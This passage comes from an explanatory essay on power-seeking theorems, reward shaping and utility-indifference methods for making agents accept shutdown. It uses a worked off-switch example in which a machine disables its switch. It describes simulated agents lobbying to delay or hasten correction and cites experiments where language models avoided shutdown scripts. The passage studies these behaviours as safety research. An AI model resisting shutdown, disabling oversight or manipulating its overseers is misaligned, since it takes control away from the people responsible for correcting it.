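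An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By this measure, disabling the switch in the off-switch example does not seek power. P has only one action, so under the same random rewards it has a POWER of 1/2, no more than Off. Working seeks more POWER, because it usually keeps the machine in W, where it can still choose. But if P stood for nine states that the machine could move among freely, disabling the switch would seek more POWER than working. It would lead to a POWER of 0.9, while working would lead to at most 0.875, because W cannot have a POWER above 11/12 and there is a 10% chance of ending up in Off. POWER depends on a distribution of possible goals, so editing the machine's own reward function doesn't change these figures. The figures can therefore supply the fixed list that the argument needs.

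When Turner and colleagues claim that "most" reward functions favour power, they are counting the permutations of each reward function, which keep the same set of rewards but assign them to different states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour that action as favour the alternative.

For example, a reward function that gives 1 in two of the eight states and 0 in the rest has 28 permutations. When policies are judged by average reward per step, going right is optimal and going left isn't in 11 of them, and the reverse is true in 8. In 18 of them, ending up outside the terminal state is optimal and ending up in it isn't, and the reverse is true in only 4.

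The proof relies on a symmetry in which everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room. Swapping the two rooms' rewards turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. Swapping them again restores the original, so no two left-favouring functions become the same right-favouring one. At least as many reward functions therefore favour going right as going left. The right room also lets the agent stay in the counterpart of A2, and because of this extra option, going right does better than going left for at least one reward function.

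This proof holds for any discount factor, but it requires an environment with a suitable symmetry. Another result, for average reward, applies more widely. If an agent can remain in a state forever, and could reach another such state instead, then at least as many permutations make it optimal to end up elsewhere as to end up in that state. An agent can never leave a terminal state, so ending up elsewhere means never entering it. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man. With the rules of movement fixed, most permutations of any reward function make it optimal to avoid being caught immediately, although few of them resemble the game's normal scoring.

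Seeking POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which it is suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions that benefit greatly from a state can raise its POWER, whereas a count of reward functions weights them all equally, however much each one benefits.

Permuting rewards, unlike rescaling or shaping them, generally changes which policies are optimal. In the original off-switch example, suppose the owner swaps the rewards for a step in P and a step in Off, so that the machine earns 0 in P and 1 in Off. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 10, and disabling it is worth 0. Rescaling or shaping any of the 28 reward functions would change neither its optimal actions nor the tallies above. The theorems compare reward functions that lead to different behaviour, so they don't apply to policy-preserving transformations of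 a single reward function.

### Thorstad's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) continues a critique begun in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The critique targets the thesis that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which state something much weaker, don't support this thesis, for three reasons.

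The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which fall far short of disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to be in the best position to achieve its goals may want to save the whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they label this a conjecture and say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad's objection is therefore convincing against anyone who treats the conjecture as proved. It matters less to the owner of the off-switch machine, who already has a problem if the machine avoids shutdown.

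Thorstad's second objection uses an example called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if Turner and colleagues accept this, they can easily solve the problem they describe by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next, they give up the counting method they used to show that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

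Dreamland changes the environment and leaves the reward function alone, so it isn't a counterexample to the argument about reward changes. The first answer is also unattractive because extra states attract an agent only if its reward function distinguishes between them. In the off-switch example, if we replace Off with a thousand connected states that all give 0 reward, the value of being there is still 0, working in W is still worth 8.29, and the machine still disables its switch.

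Turner and colleagues could reply that the states open to a surviving agent differ in ways that matter for realistic goals, whereas the states of Dreamland don't. This is plausible, since someone who builds a parcel-sorting machine will reward it for something that happens to parcels. But it is an assumption about which goals are realistic, which the theorem doesn't supply. Thorstad is right about this, because a count of permutations depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and predicts behaviour only if that division matches what agents are likely to value.

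The remaining objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by counting permutations of its values. An agent that values shutdown most will choose shutdown, even if most permutations of its values would have led it to do something else. The count would matter if the agent could easily have had one of those other sets of values, but Thorstad doubts this. He gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and who could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

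Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some permutations may be much more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard. Their model doesn't include a training process, so it can't be used to estimate how hard. Thorstad's comparison can't settle the matter either, since it depends on the assumption that an AI system's values will be about as stable and well founded as a decent person's. There is no such dispute about a known reward function, because its optimal policies can be calculated directly.

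### Power without counting states

Tarsney's approach avoids some of these problems. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). In the simplest definition, one position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

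Tarsney supposes that the agent's goals are drawn at random, treating all outcomes alike and ruling out no possible goal. Such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the set of lotteries available from that position extends beyond the other position's set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could normally have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing.

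This definition doesn't measure power by the number of states, so Dreamland's size alone can't make shutdown look powerful. If outcomes concern only the world outside, the agent gains nothing by entering Dreamland that it couldn't get by staying outside and doing nothing. If outcomes include which sheep the agent counts, Dreamland and the rooms each offer something the other lacks, and neither ranks above the other under this definition.

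Tarsney also tries a looser definition that allows outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues relabel states. A position that offers strictly more lotteries under this definition is sometimes no more likely to be chosen, because the extra lottery may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway.

No definition of this kind can rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes and hates the third prefers the first position, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, over the second, where its chance is 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second position,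 where its chance of getting it is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Which position a randomly chosen agent is more likely to prefer therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

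## Why changing the value of being powerful need not change its pursuit

Giving P a potential of 5 halved its value but didn't change what the machine does. A larger potential can reduce P's value to zero, or make P the lowest-valued state in the environment, and the machine will still disable its switch to get there.

### Erasing and reversing the value of P

If the owner again uses each state's original value as its potential, every state is worth 0. P is then no better than Off, but working in W for one step before disabling the switch still loses 0.71.

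*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Ng and colleagues with suggesting this potential as an aid to learning. The learner already has the optimal values and only needs to find out how much worse the other actions are. But the designer has to solve the problem before choosing the potential.

Now suppose the potential is 15 in P and 0 elsewhere. Each step in P earns 1 + 0.9 × 15 − 15 = −0.5, so P is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. A machine that started in Off would do better than one that started in P. But entering P now earns 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so disabling the switch is still worth 13.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 9.

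| | Original reward | Φ = original value | Φ = 15 in P only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for working in W | 1 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Reward for disabling the switch | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Reward for a step in P | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Value of W | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Value of P | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Value of Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action gap for working in W | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Skalse and Abate suggest thinking of the potential as "credit" attached to a state. An agent that starts in P loses the whole credit, whatever it does. An agent that enters P from W receives the credit on entry and loses it afterwards, and discounting makes the two amounts cancel. The value of P covers only the reward the agent receives after reaching P, so it includes the loss but not the credit gained on entry.

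Differences in state value therefore don't measure an incentive. P is worth 1 more than W under the original reward, the same as W in the first calculation, and 14 less in the second, but these figures compare machines that start in different states. A machine in W chooses between two actions, and the value of each action includes the reward for the step itself. The difference between those two values, the action gap, is 0.71 in all three cases.

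Rescaling and some other policy-preserving changes alter the size of the gap, so its size still needs to be interpreted with some care. Only whether the gap is zero stays the same under every policy-preserving change.

### Average value and POWER

Shaping has a similar effect on measures that average over many possible goals. Let A(s) be the average optimal value of state s over some distribution of reward functions. If we apply the same positive affine rescaling to every reward function in the distribution, then

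A′(s) = cA(s) + b/(1 − γ)

and the states keep their order. If we shape every reward function with the same potential, then

A′(s) = A(s) − Φ(s)

and a suitable Φ can put the states in any order at all.

Under a shared rescaling, the POWER measure of Turner and colleagues becomes

POWER′(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [cV(s) + b/(1 − γ) − cR(s) − b]
= c × POWER(s) + b

so the ranking of states again stays the same. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this result.

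The rescaling has to be the same for every reward function. Suppose two goals are equally likely. One gives a reward of 1 in terminal state X, the other gives 2 in terminal state Y, and neither gives any other reward. X then has a POWER of 0.5 and Y has a POWER of 1. If we multiply only the first goal's rewards by 10, X's POWER rises to 5, which is higher than Y's, although neither goal's optimal policies have changed.

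Shaping is more awkward. Turner and colleagues define POWER for rewards that depend only on the current state, but a shaping term also depends on the next state. We therefore have to decide how much of the shaped reward to subtract. If we subtract only the original R(s), then

POWER′(s) = POWER(s) − (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

and shaping can reverse the ranking. But the agent also receives −Φ(s) whatever it does in s, so we could reasonably subtract R(s) − Φ(s) instead. The two potentials then cancel and POWER doesn't change.

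The choice matters in the version of the off-switch example where P stands for nine states that the machine can move among freely. With random rewards between 0 and 1, each of the nine has a POWER of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for Off. Under the first convention, adding a potential of 4.5 to all nine states in every reward function lowers their POWER to 0.9 − 4.5/9 = 0.4, below that of Off. Disabling the switch now leads to a POWER of 0.4 and working to at least 0.82, so working becomes the action that seeks more POWER. But each reward function still has the same optimal policies, so disabling the switch is optimal for the same number of reward functions as before.

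A theorem of Turner and colleagues counts against the first convention. With these rewards and this discount factor, the POWER of two states can differ by at most 0.1 if an agent can move between them in one step in either direction, because an agent in one state can soon do whatever it could have done from the other. Under the first convention, a potential of 4.5 on one of the nine states would put its POWER 0.5 below that of its neighbours, even though the agent has no less control there. It is safer to use the second convention or to calculate POWER before adding any shaping. The same applies when estimating POWER by averaging value functions from agents that all trained with the same shaping bonus.

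### Turning the means into an end

The incentive can also survive when γ is 0, so that only the next reward counts. If each action's reward is set to its original value, the machine receives 9 for disabling the switch, 8.29 for working in W, 10 for each step in P and 0 in Off. It disables the switch because 9 is more than 8.29.

This calculation changes the discount factor as well as the rewards, so it is not strictly a reward transformation, but the optimal policy is the same. The machine now disables the switch because the act itself is rewarded, rather than to work in P later. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts a longer construction with this step and notes that such actions remain rewarded, "only terminally rather than instrumentally".

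An agent with γ = 0 has no instrumental incentives, so a test for those incentives alone would pass this machine. The owner could also make the opposite mistake, by treating the reward of 13.5 for disabling the switch in the second calculation as a bonus that can be deleted without affecting the task. Deleting it would make disabling worth 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and the machine would leave the switch alone. But this has the same effect as keeping the original reward function and adding a penalty of 13.5 for disabling, since 9 − 13.5 is also −4.5.

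### When value leaks into the reward

These calculations might suggest that it is harmless to reward an agent for reaching valuable states. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous if nothing takes the extra reward back. They say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it is a mixture

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1. Because they score policies by average reward per step, the value of a state here means how much more than the average the agent can expect to collect from there.

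In a three-state example, the agent must pass through an instrumental state, with reward −1, to reach a terminal state with reward M. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the common state at each step, the instrumental state's value is 18.63 higher than the common state's, and the terminal state's is 19.81 higher. Suppose we train the agent on a mixture of reward and value, with weight β on value, and set the common state's reward to 0. The mixture then gives −1 + 19.63β in the instrumental state. Once β exceeds about 0.061, the agent does better under the mixture by staying there forever than by completing the circuit. A mixture with only about 6% value can therefore produce the worst possible result, a true reward of −1 at every step.

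Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of conflation β is, the agent in this example gets stuck if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is low enough.

Shaping with the same values would do no harm. It would add 18.63 to the reward when the agent enters the instrumental state and 1.19 when it moves on to the terminal state, then subtract 19.81 when it returns to the common state. Apart from rounding, these sum to zero. Staying in the instrumental state would add nothing, because the potential would not change. The mixture instead adds a share of that state's value at every step the agent stays there.

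This kind of mixture can arise when a system learns a reward function from human choices. When people compare two moves from the same state, they consider what each move will lead to, so their choices depend on the values of the next states. A common learning method assumes that the choices depend only on the rewards within the moves, so it explains a preference for one next state by giving that state a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

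In the three-state example with a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the common state, an agent trained on this learned reward gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. The circuit is worth completing only if M is above 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the agent would gain by completing it. With longer comparisons, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

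The theorems about agents getting stuck cover only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real cases. But they point to a similar failure in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function gave a high reward at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

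Conflating reward with value could even give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If the designer wants the agent to shut itself down, the steps towards shutdown have a high value. A reward function that includes some of this value will reward the agent for being close to shutting down, so the agent may stay on to keep receiving that reward.

The outcome depends on whether the reward function includes the cancelling term. Marklund and colleagues contrast their result with work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on using the optimal advantage, the value of an action minus the value of its state, as the reward. This preserves the optimal policies. The first calculation also produced this reward, since shaping with the original value function makes each action's average reward equal to its advantage. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents performed poorly in several environments when the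 learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Reading incentives from a learned function

An auditor who finds that a machine's learned value function assigns −5 to P cannot safely conclude that the machine won't try to reach P. Wiewiora's equivalence result shows that, for a broad class of methods for choosing actions, a learner with shaping rewards behaves indistinguishably from one that has the potential built into its initial action values instead. With a potential of 15 in P, the first learner would end up valuing P at −5 and the second at 10.

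The auditor should instead compare the values of different actions in the same state. In W, both learners would assign 9 to disabling the switch and 8.29 to working. If the auditor has only the state values, calculating these action values also requires the rewards and transition probabilities.

A learned reward function is harder to interpret because each reward covers only one step. In the second calculation, the machine loses 0.5 for every step in P, which looks like an aversion to being protected. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) argues that a measure of how good a reward function is should not change under shaping or rescaling, because otherwise functionally equivalent rewards could get different scores. A measure of power-seeking should not change under them either, but the average reward in protected states does.

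### Canonical forms

One way to pass this test is to convert each reward function to a canonical form before examining it. This means choosing one representative from every group of equivalent reward functions, much as we reduce 2/4 and 3/6 to 1/2 before comparing them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a simple recipe. Choose any fixed policy π, calculate its value function Vπ under the reward function in question, and set

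canonical reward for a in s = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′) − Vπ(s)

This amounts to shaping with Vπ as the potential and then averaging over the possible next states. Shaping R beforehand with a potential Φ lowers Vπ by Φ, so the two changes cancel. The averaging removes any S′-redistribution.

In the off-switch example, let π be the policy that never disables the switch. Under the original rewards, Vπ is 5.26 in W and 10 in P, so the canonical reward for disabling is 0 + 9 − 5.26 = 3.74. With a potential of 15 in P, it is 13.5 − 4.5 − 5.26, which is also 3.74. With the original values as potentials, it is 0 + 0 + 3.74. This canonical reward is the only nonzero one, which makes the incentive easier to see than in the three reward functions. It equals the amount the machine gains by disabling the switch instead of never doing so.

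Skalse and Abate note that a canonical form keeps one number per state for each action beyond the first. The machine has a second action only in W, so only one number remains. Halving all the rewards would halve this number to 1.87. *STARC* removes this difference in scale too, by dividing each canonical reward function by a measure of its size. After that, only the sign of the number matters. It is positive if the machine should disable the switch, negative if it should not, and zero if the two actions tie.

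Other canonical forms are less convenient for this purpose. EPIC, an earlier method by Gleave and colleagues, removes shaping by averaging rewards over randomly chosen states and actions. It doesn't require knowledge of how the environment works, but the average includes transitions that can never happen, such as a jump from Off to P. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), rewards for impossible transitions are often arbitrary and can introduce errors. EPIC also does not remove S′-redistribution.

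Jenner and colleagues avoid the impossible transitions by choosing, from all the shaped versions of a reward function, the one with the smallest sum of squared rewards over the possible transitions. If all five possible transitions in the off-switch example have equal weight, this version gives a reward of about 0.03 for disabling the switch and 0.28 for each step in P. These figures are useful for comparisons because they are the same for every shaped version of the original reward, but they don't show that the machine gains 3.74 by disabling the switch.

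Canonical forms also let us measure how far apart two reward functions are. The distances that Skalse and colleagues define are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function loses little return under the other. They tested how well various distances correlated with the return lost, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation was 0.856 for a distance based on the recipe above and 0.778 for EPIC.

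Estimating these distances from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself as about 0.90, when the true distance was 0. They think this happened because the method sums absolute values, so all the noise adds to the distance. The estimates still put the alternatives in the expected order, with the shaped copy closest and a reward function of the opposite sign furthest away at 1.71.

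Even an exact distance above zero doesn't show that a new reward function has removed the incentive. In the version where the machine can idle in W, raising the reward for idling from 0 to 1.5 raises its canonical reward from −1 to 0.5, so the distance between the two reward functions is above zero. But the canonical reward for disabling the switch is still 3.74, and disabling it is still the only optimal action.

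## Shutdown and the conditions under which the guarantee fails

The proofs that rescaling and shaping preserve the optimal policies assume that the process never ends. The off-switch example meets this condition because the machine stays in Off forever and receives 0 at every step. Many programs instead end the episode (one complete run) when the machine shuts down. This makes no difference under the original rewards, since the missing rewards are all 0. But if someone adds a constant or a potential, the machine no longer receives the added rewards for staying in Off, and its optimal policy can change.

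### A constant that stops at shutdown

Suppose the owner subtracts the same positive amount from every reward. If the subtraction continues in Off, this is a positive affine rescaling and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If it stops at shutdown, the machine can avoid further subtractions by entering Off, so shutdown becomes more attractive relative to staying on.

| Amount subtracted per step | Value of Off | Value of P | Disable the switch | Never disable it |
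|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5.26 |
| 2 everywhere, including Off | −20 | −10 | −11 | −14.74 |
| 0.9 while the machine runs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 while the machine runs | 0 | −10 | −11 | −5.26 |

Subtracting 2 from the reward everywhere leaves the action gap for working in W at 0.71. But if the subtraction is 0.9 and applies only while the machine runs, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.53 and disabling it is worth 0, so the machine leaves it alone.

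Without any subtraction, disabling the switch immediately is better than working for one step first by 0.71. Subtracting b at each step while the machine runs reduces this advantage to 0.71 − 0.9b. The subtractions that the machine avoids in Off are worth 10b in total, and working in W gives it a 10% chance of reaching Off one step later, so the expected gain from working first is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10b = 0.9b. The advantage of disabling the switch disappears when b reaches about 0.79.

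When b is above 1, every step of work earns less than 0 and the machine does best in Off. When b is 2, it keeps working in W only because working is its fastest route to shutdown. If it could also press its own off-switch, for an original reward of 0, pressing would now be worth −2 and working −5.26, so the machine would press it immediately.

Adding a constant to the reward while the machine runs can also create an incentive to disable the switch. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.17 to the original machine and disabling it is worth 9, so the machine leaves it alone. Adding 0.5 to the reward for every step of operation makes staying on more valuable. The two values rise to 13.76 and 14, and the machine now disables the switch.

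### Potentials at the end of an episode

Shaping has a similar problem. Over n steps it adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The first term vanishes in an endless process but remains in an episode that ends after n steps. It depends on the agent's actions, which determine where and when the episode ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The agent can end the episode in one for a reward of 0 or in the other for a reward of 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. When γ is 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the worse ending. It does this whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

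The remedy is to give the final state a potential of zero. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward from the last step, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state then fails to cancel. The condition also applies to episodes that stop at a time limit. Any state might then be the last. The last state must have a potential of zero in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it.

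According to Grześ, Ng and colleagues required in their original paper that the shaping reward in a goal state be zero when there is no discounting, but they did not consider the goal's potential. That potential still affects the agent because it is part of the reward for the step into the goal.

### Paying the machine for shutdown

If Off has a potential of 10 and the other states have a potential of 0, the step into Off gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and every later step in Off loses 1. Those losses total 10 when discounted to the arrival in Off and 9 when discounted to the step before, so they exactly cancel the gain.

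If the program stops when the machine enters Off, the machine never pays those later charges. It simply receives 9 for shutting down. The value V of never disabling the switch then satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V + 0.1 × 9

so V = 1.9/0.19 = 10. Disabling the switch is still worth 9, and the machine leaves it alone.

This change removes the incentive because it breaks the condition for invariance. Working in W now yields 1.9 on average instead of 1, and no later reward cancels the extra 0.9. The optimal policy changes from disabling the switch to leaving it alone, as it must if the incentive is to disappear. A constant that stops at shutdown works the same way. Subtracting b while the machine runs has the same effect on its choices as adding 9b on entry to Off, so the subtractions of 0.9 and 2 in the table were equivalent to additions of 8.1 and 18.

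Researchers have proposed reward adjustments like this under the name utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator. A capable system that intended to misbehave would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposes adjusting the utility of every outcome in which the explosives go off, by subtracting the average utility of such outcomes and adding the average utility of outcomes with the same history but no explosion. The system then gains nothing by changing the probability of an explosion. The designer can make this adjustment without understanding the utility function, as long as they can modify it.

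Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, which includes preserving their ability to shut it down. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards it for shutting down after a press. If the programmers press the button, the agent also receives a correction:

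correction = expected normal utility without a press − expected shutdown utility after a press

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses through shutdown, and the second cancels whatever it would gain from it. Soares and colleagues prove that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like a normal agent that believes nobody will press the button.

The off-switch example is consistent with this result. If nobody would ever shut the machine down, working in W forever would be worth 10 and disabling the switch would be worth 9. Neither value changes if shutdown is possible and yields 9, which is the value of continuing in W discounted by one step.

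### Getting the amount right

A reward of 9 for shutdown makes the machine exactly indifferent to being shut down, but other amounts also stop it from interfering with the switch. Below 7.1, it disables the switch. Above about 11.1, it presses the switch itself if it can. Between these amounts it does neither, because either action uses a step it could spend working.

The margin for error shrinks when the machine loses less reward by interfering. If it can disable or press the switch and still earn 0.9 for that step, the compensating reward must lie between about 8.8 and 9.2. Soares and colleagues make the general point that the compensating reward must be closer to the exact amount when manipulation loses the agent less.

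Setting the compensating reward for shutdown too low or too high provably leads to manipulation. If it is too low, the agent will give up some reward to make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to make them more likely to press it, and might deliberately cause harm so that they shut it down.

Their proof shows why the guarantee for affine rescaling doesn't help here. The guarantee requires rescaling the whole utility function, not just the shutdown utility. Rescaling the shutdown utility alone preserves the agent's preferences about what to do after the shutdown button is pressed, but it changes how a press compares with normal operation, so it can change what the agent does before the press.

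*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) demonstrates both errors in a simulated car factory. The agent initially earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the remaining resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for delay at 1.5 or less and for an earlier press at 2.5 or more. It refrained from lobbying only at 2.

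The designer would have to find this amount before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to influence their choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the correction itself when someone presses the button.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends this to an agent whose reward function people can replace repeatedly through an input terminal. With each replacement, the agent receives

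payment = value of continuing under the old function − value of continuing under the new one

Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function were never going to change. In another version of the car factory, an agent without these payments lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to, while an agent with them never lobbied, however much power it had.

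The same correction works when an agent changes jobs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. If the robot adds up the rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. If a correction cancels the expected reward from drinks when the robot changes jobs, the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and it still serves anyone wearing one later.

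### What an indifferent machine neglects

With an added reward of 9, W is worth 10 to the machine whether or not its switch works, so the machine would not give up even 0.01 of reward to repair the switch if it were wearing out.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery will make no sacrifice, however small, to ensure that the machinery stops safely when somebody presses the button. Even if the shutdown utility penalises unstoppable machinery severely, the correction rises by the same amount and cancels the penalty.

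A small benefit can also lead the agent to disable the switch. Suppose the agent can reuse parts of the switch, so that disabling it earns 1.01 instead of 0. Disabling is then worth 10.01, while leaving the switch alone is worth 10. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a similar example and considers letting a human decide whenever the agent is indifferent. But an agent with exact compensation is indifferent whenever it can shut down, so it would have to defer to the human each time and would lose most of its autonomy.

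In his 2019 paper, Holtman finds the same sensitivity in the car factory. The agent neither pressed nor disabled the button if doing so reduced production by 1% for one step, but it was willing to do either if that increased production by 1%. Holtman proposes making interference difficult. For example, the machine could run only while it receives signed permission messages from an operations centre, so that to disable the switch it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

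Holtman also proposes to prevent neglect with a large penalty whenever the agent could no longer perform acceptably after a press. In one simulation, the equipment for building electric cars breaks at the tenth step unless the agent gives up one car at the third step to protect it. An agent with compensation alone built electric cars for three steps after the press, until the equipment broke, and then had nothing useful to do. An agent that also had the penalty protected the equipment. The penalty also applies in the hypothetical future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation, so it doesn't create a new reason to lobby.

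This is an improvement, but it protects only what the reward function measures after the press. Holtman describes a subsidiary agent that builds petrol engines. The reward function counts only finished cars, so the main agent has no reason to ensure it can stop the engine builder. Holtman assumes that agents will usually want control over their subsidiaries anyway, because their own plans may change. That is plausible, but compensation doesn't guarantee it. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that causal indifference, a later method, does give an agent a reason to prepare for shutdown, but not to keep people properly informed.

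The agent acts as if the button will never be pressed, which causes other problems. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button is then left unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent that amount after tails too, which makes building the arm worth 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the correction might fix this, but they consider the agent's neglect of shutdown equipment harder to fix. Holtman's method calculates the correction from the actual situation at the time of the press, so a bad outcome lowers it.

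Compensation calculated from the actual situation can still be too low. In a second version of Holtman's 2020 factory scenario, people who see petrol cars still coming off the line after a change of reward function assume a fault and wreck the equipment. The agent calculates its compensation by imagining that it ignores the change, so the damage that would follow lowers the compensation. At some intermediate levels of lobbying power, the agent therefore lobbies to delay the change. Holtman found no such lobbying at the highest levels tested.

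Holtman calls another effect "bureaucratic blindness". Just before the change to electric cars, the agent may stop production to install new petrol-car equipment that it will never use. It can predict the change, but it plans as if the change will not happen. Holtman compares this to a government agency that keeps paying out grants under an old policy until the day a new one takes effect. An owner might accept this waste in exchange for an agent that doesn't try to influence the decision.

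Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the correction is also unprotected, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward function, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction but makes its indifference slightly inexact.

### How much of the shutdown problem remains

Researchers disagree about which of these faults matter. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends agents that want to shut down and argues that their incentive to manipulate people is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest, since an agent with access to its own off-button, for instance, could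 press it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the alternative is a catastrophe. Thorstad also leaves aside the repair of safety equipment. On this narrower view, some faults of compensation matter less. Excessive compensation would still be a serious fault, because it makes shutdown attractive even when the machine is working well. With compensation of 18, a machine that could press its own switch would do so at the first step and never do any work.

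Thorstad mainly argues that the usual arguments don't show it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. One reason is that a request to shut down carries information. A system that cares about people's preferences may want to continue until somebody asks it to stop, and then want to stop, much as a dog may drop something it would rather eat when its owner tells it to. But the off-switch machine's reward depends only on work, and a request changes neither that reward nor the machine's chances of earning it. Thorstad's point therefore gives us a reason to doubt that real systems resemble the machine, but it doesn't change what the machine would do.

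Thorstad finds the experimental evidence limited too. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown script. GPT-5, Grok 4 and o3 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving that instruction priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate test, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, and that none of the tasks involved serious harm.

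Thorstad also warns that some methods of preventing resistance carry a high "safety tax", meaning the agent performs its task less well. Compensation has this drawback too. With compensation of 9, the machine leaves its switch alone, but it works for only ten steps on average before somebody shuts it down.

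## What it costs to remove the incentive by changing the reward

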